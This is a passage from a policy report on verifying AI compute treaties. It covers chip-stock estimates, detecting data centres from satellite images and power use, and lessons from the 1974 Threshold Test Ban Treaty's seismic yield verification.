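Stock estimates are more useful for exposing very large lies. If a state declared 500,000 chips but had 2 million, an estimate with a k of 1.5 would raise an alarm more than 99% of the time. This limits how much a state can leave out of its first declaration, when inspectors have no earlier inventory to compare it with.

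Open-source estimates are also better at revealing hidden chips in countries that have few. If a country declares 20,000 H100-equivalents, hiding another 10,000 increases its stock by half, and a verifier with a k of 1.5 would notice half the time. If it declares 8,000 and hides the same 10,000, the chance of detection rises to 95%. In practice, the error may be larger for countries with few chips, because Epoch AI groups many smaller owners under "Other" and has no full breakdown of that category.

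An estimate that agrees with a declaration limits how large a secret programme can be. If outsiders estimate 1 million with a k of 1.5 and the state has declared 1 million, the verifier can be about 95% confident that the hidden stock is below 500,000. A secret programme the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would then be very unlikely, but one not much smaller than SpaceXAI's would still be possible. This bound depends on the estimate not being systematically too low.

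Changes over time can be easier to estimate than totals. If Epoch AI always assumes a price 10% too high, its count will be about 9% too low in every quarter, but the growth rate will be right. A verifier could therefore see whether sales to a country had stopped after it promised to buy no more chips. This works only if the error stays constant. If analysts misjudge when one generation of chips replaced another, the trend will be wrong too. Correcting that mistake for Google's chips changed the estimate of their total computing power by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only about 5%.

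A verifier could also accept the existing stock as a baseline and track only new deliveries. In its January 2026 data, Epoch AI estimated sales of H100s and H200s in the fourth quarter of 2024 at about 681,000, with a 90% interval of 580,000 to 797,000, or a k of about 1.2. If a verifier could estimate deliveries to a single country equally well, an estimate for a quarter in which the country received 50,000 chips would usually be within about 10,000 of the truth. For a stock of 1 million, the same relative error would be 200,000. But small errors would accumulate from quarter to quarter, and the method would not find chips hidden before the baseline.

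### What the manufacturers know

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much access to serial numbers or sales ledgers would reduce the error for a whole country. Trainium2 gives some idea of how much a single company figure can reduce it. From evidence about Amazon's data centres, Epoch AI modelled a total of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, an error factor of about 1.4. Amazon's statement that it had 1.4 million reduced the error to roughly 10%. At that level of error (k = 1.1), a verifier would have an even chance of noticing 100,000 chips hidden beyond a declared million.

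If an entire country were as open as CoreWeave and the error factor fell to 1.03, the smallest hidden stock the verifier could detect with 95% probability would drop from 1.25 million chips in the central example to about 61,000. That threshold would still be six times too high to detect a cluster of 10,000 chips.

Sales ledgers would remove most of the guesswork about prices and product mix. Such records can be precise. Cambricon's annual report states that the company produced 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. An inspector would still have to confirm that the other 10,237 were in a warehouse. A ledger also records only the first buyer. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many on to China. Nvidia's ledger would have shown an ordinary sale to Supermicro.

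With a register of serial numbers, like the one in MIRI's draft, inspectors could identify 10,000 missing chips by their serial numbers whether the country held 1 million chips or 10 million. But they would also have to check that the declared chips were there, and a state that controlled its own chipmaker could leave some chips out of the factory's records.

Manufacturers' records can reveal missing chips that a national estimate would probably not detect. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If a country that had declared 1 million H100-equivalents secretly held these as well, a national estimate with a k of 1.5 would raise an alarm only 11% of the time. But Nvidia's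 count did not show where the chips had gone, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

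## Finding and sizing data centres from satellite images and power supply

Chips that drop out of sales records, like the 50,000 that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites, still need a building, electricity and cooling to run. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Once analysts know where a data centre is, they can use the images to estimate its size. Finding an unannounced one is much harder, and there is little evidence on how often analysts would succeed.

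### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images, measures their fans and compares the units with the specifications of hundreds of products. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

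IT power, the electricity that reaches the servers and network equipment, is somewhat lower than the cooling capacity because lighting and power supplies also produce heat. Epoch AI assumes that a whole site draws at most 1.2 times its IT power if a large cloud company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. On that assumption, the Omaha building has between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

To convert a data centre's megawatts into H100-equivalents, an analyst has to know which chips it contains. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. A 190 MW building could have the same roof in either case,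 but it would hold about 160,000 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 435,000 at the second.

The table lists the possible error at each step. The figure for occupancy is an illustration.

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Cooling equipment to IT power | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases |
| IT power to the power of the whole site | About 17%, if the true ratio is 1.4 and the analyst assumes 1.2 |
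| IT power to H100-equivalents | Up to a factor of 2.7, if the chips could be from either mix at Omaha |
| Installed cooling to installed chips (occupancy) | A factor of 2, if the building is half empty |
| Peak speed to training compute (utilisation) | A factor of about 1.3 |

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, but the errors have been smaller in practice. The model's predictions were almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, and its other predictions fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. However, Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data, which accounts for some of this agreement.

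If 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, the error factor at the 90% level is about 1.5. A verifier that accepted a 5% false-alarm rate would have an 84% chance of noticing that a site had twice its declared IT power. If it also could not tell which of the two Omaha mixes the site used, the combined error factor for the site's computing power would be about 1.9, and the chance of noticing a doubling would be only slightly above 50%.

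Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a power use of 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the mistake because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power, but a more plausible figure might have gone unnoticed. Using several sources makes such errors less likely. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

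Occupancy is harder to check. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* cites coloured artefacts left in the image by moving fans as evidence that one building was operating. The artefacts show that the cooling was on, but not how many racks were full. An honest owner with a half-empty building could therefore be wrongly suspected of exceeding a treaty threshold.

A declared site could also hide extra chips. Another 10,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha would add only 5% to its computing power. With an error factor of 1.5, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 7%. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says chips could be hidden in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly contain none. It suggests having inspectors compare the building with its declared design and using satellite images to check for undeclared construction.

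### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) applies these methods to two sites. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, compared visible-light images, many of them free, with company announcements and public records. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings and lack distinctive equipment.

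Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. A satellite image from the previous day supported the claim. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not seem to be nearing completion until August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

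The company had also promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025. The images showed that this was unrealistic, and Khazna's April update gave December 2026 for the first phase. In Ajman, the satellite images showed that a company was exaggerating its progress. A state breaking a treaty would instead understate its progress, and might not announce the site at all.

The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 200,000 chips. The local utility had published a satellite image that labelled two substations as 8 and 150 MW. The study inferred that a third substation, which looked about as large as the 150 MW one, had a similar capacity. This was broadly right, since the utility said xAI had asked for a second 150 MW, which would bring the total to 300. But the inference depended on the utility's labels. Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment gave about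 200 to 500 MW, a range that contains the true figure but is too wide to check a declaration closely.

Counting turbines was more exact than estimating power. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site, but photographs from an aircraft showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This is the study's closest example of policing a treaty limit. The count worked because turbines stand outdoors, where they can be counted from above, and because residents already knew where to look.

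Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing industry, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. The number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from an image. In response, the study argues that images can still independently confirm visible equipment and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity.

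Later results from Epoch AI suggest that power capacity is easier to estimate than Heim and Pilz expected, but actual power use is still hard to observe because an ordinary satellite image does not show how fast the cooling fans are turning. Analysts usually infer the type of chip from the owner's purchases, so their estimates would be much worse for a government that kept its purchases secret. Images taken during construction might help them estimate the number of chips, because the layout of the foundations can indicate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

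Thermal images could also show whether a building is in use, but a Bitcoin mine gives off heat just as an AI data centre does. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the British company SatVu has photographed the heat from a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu launched a second satellite with similar resolution in March 2026.

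### How small is too small?

An H100 and its share of a server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 130 MW and 10,000 draw about 13 MW. Cooling and other overheads would raise the smaller figure to 16 to 18 MW. The larger cluster is within the range the Federation of American Scientists studied. The smaller one is well below that range, but it could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in little more than a day.

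Newer chips do more work per watt, which makes the problem worse. The table compares H100s with three sites in Epoch AI's database, including a small one in Portugal described in *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*. All figures use IT power.

| Chips | H100-equivalents per MW | Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents in 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 770 | 13 MW | 38,000 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 840 | 12 MW | 42,000 |
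| Start Campus Sines | 970 | 10 MW | 48,000 |
| CoreWeave Chester | 1,070 | 9 MW | 54,000 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 2,290 | 4 MW | 114,000 |

If Omaha's projected mix became typical, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 44 MW, which is also below the study's range.

*How to Catch a GPU* explains that satellite detection gets difficult below about 10 MW because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall towers looks odd beside a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

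At 1 MW, operators can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-chip cluster fits in a 12-metre container, with outdoor units that resemble ordinary commercial air conditioning. With the 2028 chip mix at Omaha, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 4 MW, too little to need large cooling towers. A cluster that stands out today could therefore resemble an ordinary commercial building within a few years.

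### Searching without an address

The 10 MW limit rests largely on one small test. Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images of buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show the size at which detection fails. The test also used sites whose locations were known, whereas a search would have to find the sites as well as recognise them.

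A study by the Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic, finding satellite images poorly suited to identifying even very large data centres from scratch because the buildings can look too generic. It describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. Clymer's result suggests that the study underestimates how well data centres can be recognised in images, but the study is probably right about the difficulty of the search as a whole.

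Epoch AI's discoveries usually begin with a tip. For example, it learned from the press that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, looked for freshly cleared land there, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret site might have no press report to narrow the search to one county and no similar building to compare it with.

Searching a whole country with commercial images would be expensive. They cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one sweep of 9.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of China or the United States, would cost more than $140 million at the lowest price. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite provides free images with pixels 10 metres across, which can show cleared land and new buildings. But each pixel is nearly twice as wide as one of the fans at Omaha, so analysts would have to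 buy sharper images of every promising site.

Anyone searching for data centres this way would have to sort through false leads. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. If there were 500, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 25 false leads in each sweep. Across Pilz and Heim's range, it would produce between 17 and 66.

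No newer worldwide count seems to exist. The number today is probably higher than the 2023 estimate, which likely missed data centres in China and those that companies run for themselves. Builders have also added many since. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so most of the 75 would add to the 2023 count once operating. Every 500 additional candidates would add 25 false leads.

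Searching for smaller clusters would produce more false leads. Pilz and Heim estimated that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is about enough power for 100 H100s. A 5% false-alarm rate across these sites would produce 500 to 1,500 false leads.

Under an agreement, verifiers looking for undeclared sites could exclude ordinary data centres, because these would be on the list of declared sites. False leads would instead come from other buildings that use a lot of power day and night, such as telephone exchanges, cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

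Suppose one of 500 such buildings is a hidden AI data centre, and the method has a 50% chance of flagging it and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. A flagged building would have only about a one-in-fifty chance of being the data centre, which is too weak a basis for using one of the 20 inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows in any country.

Electricity records could narrow the list, because data centres draw a high, steady load, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Some buildings would be wrongly flagged by both satellite images and power records, since a cryptocurrency mine has the same heat and steady load as a data centre. This overlap makes combining the two checks less effective than if their errors were independent, in which case two checks that each wrongly flagged 5% of buildings would both flag only about one of 500. Power monitoring also requires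 the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own gas turbines may draw little from the grid.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that suppliers' public statements and private records could also reveal a hidden data centre, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's buildings, land and utility works cost about $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a 13 MW site would involve about $156 million of spending apart from the chips and servers. That spending should produce invoices, but only the parties and their government could see most of them.

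### What public databases cover

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. An earlier edition covered 15%. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents, 46% coverage still leaves more than 20 million at sites outside the database.

Most of those chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and has not tried to list every data centre, and it warns that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Nor is 46% the probability that analysts would find an undeclared site, because the database favours large, well-publicised campuses and a violator would choose a small site that attracted little attention.

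Coverage is also poor in China, where a treaty between the United States and China would need it most. Only three of the 86 sites in a later edition are Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which attributes the gap to the limits of open sources. American local governments publish building and air-quality permits, which often give the number and capacity of a site's backup generators. Analysts have fewer such documents for many other countries, so they have to rely more on satellite images.

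### Estimates for undeclared sites

The highest published figures come from supporters of Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that owners could declare.

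The 98.5% is a share of chips, and neither it nor the other figure is the probability of finding a hidden site. The 98.5% also assumes investigators could use customer records from Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 600,000, enough for 60 clusters of 10,000. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* calls its modelling of covert projects a "current best guess" and says team members had different intuitions about it.

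*How to Catch a GPU* instead estimates how many chips have no known owner. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company, and the paper judges that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That remainder is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is several times the number of chips in Colossus.

None of these estimates is based on a test in which analysts searched for data centres they did not already know about. There also seems to be no published figure for how long it takes to find one. Researchers could run such a test cheaply by giving analysts a region, withholding all news and permits, and recording how many of the region's known data centres they found, how many other buildings they wrongly flagged, and how long they took.

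Verifiers would have to find a hidden cluster during construction, before it could start a forbidden run. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, which may allow time for many satellite sweeps. Twenty-four monthly sweeps would have a 92% chance of finding a site if each had an independent 10% chance, but they are probably not independent, because a building that looks like a warehouse in the first sweep will probably look like one in later sweeps. A cluster in an existing building may also involve no visible construction.

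All the accuracy figures for satellite methods come from sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. Analysts depend most on visible cooling equipment, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers of a large site are hard to conceal. That is reasonable for a gigawatt campus, but Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon has no reason to hide them. They can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, and 20,000 Trainium2s would equal about 13,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

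## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a numerical limit policed from a distance

On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which set a single numerical limit on underground nuclear tests. No test could have a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Each government planned to check the other mainly with seismometers outside the other's territory. From the mid-1970s until 1990, American seismologists estimated the yields of Soviet tests from their physical traces, much as analysts estimate the number of chips in a data centre by counting its cooling fans.

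### How the leaders chose 150

Verification had little to do with the choice of number. The delegations left it to their leaders, according to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by one of the delegates, who expected a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the secretary of defense insisted on it. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons development. Seismometers outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits.

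The treaty took effect almost two years after it was signed. In the meantime, the United States tested warheads and bombs at roughly two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, later testified that these tests had provided the data for several new strategic weapons, and that the United States assumed the Soviets had done the same. A compute limit announced two years ahead would encourage developers to rush in a similar way, and they could keep using any models they had trained before it took effect.

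### From a seismogram to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior like sound through air. A seismologist measures the largest wave in the first few seconds of a station's recording, divides its height by its duration, takes the logarithm and corrects for distance. The result is the explosion's magnitude at that station, and the average over many stations is its overall magnitude.

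Converting a magnitude to kilotons requires past explosions of known yield. The United States had its own tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions in Nevada:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

A magnitude of 6.2 gives a base-10 logarithm of 2.8 for the yield, or about 630 kilotons. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

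Readings of the same explosion differ between stations because the rock beneath them focuses or weakens the waves. Averaging the readings removes much of this scatter. For tests in Nevada, the Office of Technology Assessment gives yield estimates from P waves an error factor of 1.45 at the 95% level. *Statistical analysis of yield calibration curves at NTS* found a typical deviation of 1.21 for Nevada tests above 80 kilotons. If 1.21 is the factor for one standard deviation, the factor at the 95% level is also 1.45.

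Seismologists can also estimate yield from waves that travel along the Earth's surface or through its crust. Two such methods had error factors of 1.74 and 2.13 in Nevada. Combining them with P waves reduced the factor to 1.33, the value expected if the errors of the three methods are independent.

Officials usually quoted a factor-of-two uncertainty for Soviet tests. Most of it came from the lack of calibration at the Soviet site. Analysts did not know exactly how the rock there affected the seismic waves, so they widened the range to allow for systematic error.

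The factor of two can be compared with estimates of AI compute only at the same confidence level, here 90%. In 1974 officials quoted it for a 90% interval, so the error factor at that level, k, was 2. By the 1980s they quoted it for a 95% interval, which lowers k to about 1.8 and makes the same figure a more demanding claim. Both values are well below 3, the k of Epoch AI's best class of estimates for training runs.

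### Hot rock under Nevada

The Nevada formula works only where rock transmits seismic waves as it does in Nevada. The mantle beneath the American test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada formula overstates its yield. Seismologists call this difference in magnitude the bias.

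In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb, code-named Longshot, under an Alaskan island. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

The table applies the formula to a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2, about the size of the largest tests in Kazakhstan after the treaty took effect.

| Bias subtracted from the magnitude | Source of the correction | Estimated yield |
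|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: Nevada formula unadjusted | 630 kt |
| 0.2 | US government, from 1977 | 350 kt |
| 0.35 | Best fit for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | Best fit for Semipalatinsk | 170 kt |

Evernden and Marsh describe several ways to measure the bias from abroad. Surface waves largely bypass the hot mantle, so yields estimated from them need no correction, and comparing them with P-wave yields gives the bias. Hot rock also delays P waves, so the bias can be estimated from their arrival times. Soviet seismologists had published arrival times at Semipalatinsk for decades, and these implied a bias of 0.45, in agreement with the surface waves.

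Studies inside the US Defense Department found the bias in the early 1970s. According to Evernden and Marsh, the government rejected the finding until 1977 and then adopted a correction of 0.2, although the evidence pointed to at least 0.40. It raised the figure several times over the next decade.

If the verifier corrects for too little of the bias, lawful tests can often set off false alarms. Suppose the true bias is 0.45 and the verifier subtracts only 0.2. Its estimates will then tend to be about twice the true yield. With a k of 1.8, a verifier that wanted a 5% false-alarm rate would set its alarm line at about 270 kilotons, but a lawful test of 150 kilotons would cross it about 65% of the time. More stations would not help, because their estimates would all tend to be too high.

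### The accusations

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. The administration's critics and supporters argued mainly over two pieces of seismic evidence. First, several tests in Kazakhstan had much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. Second, the largest magnitudes there had risen from about 5.8 to 6.2 after the treaty's first two years, which implies that yields had roughly tripled. If the Soviets had been testing at the limit at first, they must have far exceeded it later.

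That inference depends on a guess about what the Soviets did in the first two years. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. The Soviets had also offered to let Americans calibrate the site. A country that had broken the limit would have had good reason not to make this offer, because calibration would make estimates of both past and future tests more accurate.

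The argument from magnitudes depends on the bias. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the Carter administration of introducing the 1977 correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and complained that the correction had made apparent 300-kiloton tests lawful. Under the Nevada formula, a magnitude correction of 0.2 lowers an estimate of 300 kilotons to about 170. The timing may have been convenient, but the American Longshot test had shown the same effect twelve years earlier.

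Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 from published seismic bulletins. With a bias of 0.35, they got yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface-wave data where they had it lowered the average to 150. Evernden and Marsh used a larger bias, 0.45, and still got an average of about 175 for the five largest tests. The two groups evidently used different formulas to convert magnitude to yield, so their bias figures are not interchangeable.

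Evernden and Marsh offered three explanations for the 175-kiloton figure: the tests slightly exceeded the limit, the bias was even larger, or a smaller effect, such as that of the local rock, had distorted the magnitudes. A slight excess would not necessarily have broken the treaty. Designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so both governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it would take an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely.

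Even with a perfect bias correction, some lawful tests would have appeared to exceed the limit. If a country conducts 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the error is a factor of two, there is a 92% chance that at least one estimate will reach 225. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimates above 150, depending on the method. Analysts who applied the same method to American tests found about as many above the limit. Livermore's statisticians therefore examined the whole distribution of Soviet tests and concluded that it was consistent with compliance with the limit.

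Random scatter in the yield estimates would also have made repeated cheating risky. The chance that two tests of 300 kilotons would both look like 150 or less was about 1 in 1,600. Milo Nordyke, who ran Livermore's verification programme, told senators that a country that cheated with a test of 300 or 350 kilotons also had to worry that the test might look like 450 or 500.

The argument then moved from whether the Soviets had cheated to whether seismology was good enough. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, presents the case that distant seismometers were too inaccurate for effective verification. In 1974 the American government had considered accuracy to within a factor of two adequate. In the 1980s it demanded a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy it claimed for a new on-site system. This change in the standard is a matter of record. Van der Vink and Paine believe that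 opponents of further test limits exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban, but neither was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group with its own monitoring project in the Soviet Union.

Sykes used only unclassified data, so other seismologists could check his result and argue about the bias. Nobody outside the government could do the same with the official result, because the constants in the government's formula were secret.

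### A cable beside the bomb

The American on-site system, CORRTEX, measured the explosion's shock wave directly. Technicians drilled a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable and short-circuited it at progressively shallower points, while instruments on the surface recorded how quickly the intact length shrank. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts could calculate the yield from the wave's speed.

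CORRTEX had an official error factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, though some scientists thought it was somewhat larger. The type of rock also affected the method's accuracy. In one small test in loose sediment, the standard formula gave only about 60% of the true yield. Drilling had to be precise too, because an error of one metre in the distance to the bomb could shift a 150-kiloton estimate by about 50 kilotons.

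The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using it only a few times, to calibrate the site. Seismologists could then estimate later yields from abroad with the same error factor of 1.3, and foreign technicians would not have to attend every test. For tests below about 50 kilotons, seismologists might also need seismic stations inside the Soviet Union.

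The table converts the claims to 90% intervals. Its detection probabilities assume no uncorrected bias and a 5% false-alarm rate for a party exactly at the limit.

| Method | Factor as quoted | Interval quoted | k (90%) | Detection at 1.5× the limit | Detection at 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant seismology, 1974 | 2 | 90% | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Distant seismology, 1980s | 2 | 95% | 1.8 | 31% | 62% |
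| Several wave types, uncalibrated site | 1.5 | 95% | 1.4 | 62% | 96% |
| CORRTEX, or seismology at a calibrated site | 1.3 | 95% | 1.25 | 92% | over 99% |
| Epoch AI's best class for a training run | 3 | 90% | 3 | 15% | 27% |

Private scientists reached Kazakhstan before the governments' experts did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. The Soviets also set off chemical explosions of known size near their test site so that the scientists could calibrate their instruments. This work needed Soviet permission, so it went beyond open-source work, but it did not need a treaty.

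The two governments followed in 1987, when their weapons specialists met in Geneva and designed a pair of shared tests, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both yields were supposed to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. If they fell in that range, the experiment confirmed that seismologists working from abroad had estimated the bias roughly correctly.

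In June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect, the two governments had also exchanged yields and other data from past tests. The original protocol provided for this exchange, including data on two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. The US Senate had withheld consent partly because it doubted the yield estimates, and this delayed the data that would have improved them.

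A new protocol provided for both seismic and shock-wave measurements of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The gap between this threshold and the 150-kiloton limit protected the treaty against false declarations. If a country declared 50 kilotons to avoid inspection and then tested at 150, even distant seismology with a k of 1.8 would have a 93% chance of showing that the declaration was false. MIRI's draft AI agreement has a similar gap between the training runs that need approval and the ones it bans.

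The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The last Soviet test was on 24 October, so the new protocol came into force too late for anyone to measure a Soviet explosion under it.

### What carries over to compute

A verifier of training limits could repeat the Nevada mistake by calibrating its methods on one group of developers and applying them to another. Suppose analysts infer compute from benchmark scores, and one developer needs half as much compute as its rivals to reach the same score. Every estimate of its compute will then be too high by a factor of two. With a k of 3 and an alarm line at three times the limit, a developer exactly at the limit will set off a false alarm 27% of the time instead of 5%. If the estimates were too low by a factor of two, a run at double the limit would raise an alarm only 5% of the time.

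Calibration could correct such errors. Inspectors could measure one or two training runs at each developer, and outside analysts could use the results to adjust their estimates of the rest. The measurements would have to be independent, because a developer could understate the compute of its calibration run. Many experts doubted the value of the test ban's original data exchange because neither side could confirm the yields. An auditor with access to the hardware logs would provide an independent measurement of compute, as the cable in Kazakhstan did of yield.

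Calibration would go out of date faster for AI. Kazakhstan's rock hardly changed between 1976 and 1988, so one experiment could help settle an argument about twelve years of tests. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could double its chips' peak speed, and an estimate based on last year's audit would not reflect the change. Inspectors would have to repeat the measurements with each new generation of chips or training methods. The treaty also confined weapons tests to designated sites, so the calibration continued to apply. A compute agreement would need a similar rule for large training runs.

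Seismologists could detect the explosions they had to measure, an advantage that calibration cannot give analysts of AI. A 150-kiloton explosion shows up on seismometers around the world, and instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of 0.25 kilotons, one six-hundredth of the limit, from 3,800 kilometres away. The two governments argued about how large the tests were, but they knew when and where any test near the limit had taken place. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so outsiders may not learn of it until the developer releases a model, if it ever does.

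The nuclear limit was also far above the yields at which a country could hide a test. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity can weaken some of its seismic waves by a factor of 70, but the Office of Technology Assessment did not consider this feasible above 10 kilotons, a fifteenth of the limit. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, it doubted that even a dense network inside the Soviet Union could reliably tell hidden tests from small earthquakes and mining blasts. A limit of 10^24 FLOP has no such margin, because clusters small enough to avoid detection by satellite could still exceed it within weeks.

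A forbidden training run may last for weeks, so inspectors who learn of it early enough could stop it before the model is finished. Seismologists monitoring nuclear tests did not have this advantage, because a bomb releases its energy in less than a microsecond and they could only judge a test after it was over.

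## Nuclear safeguards: numerical detection goals, with open sources as a trigger for inspection

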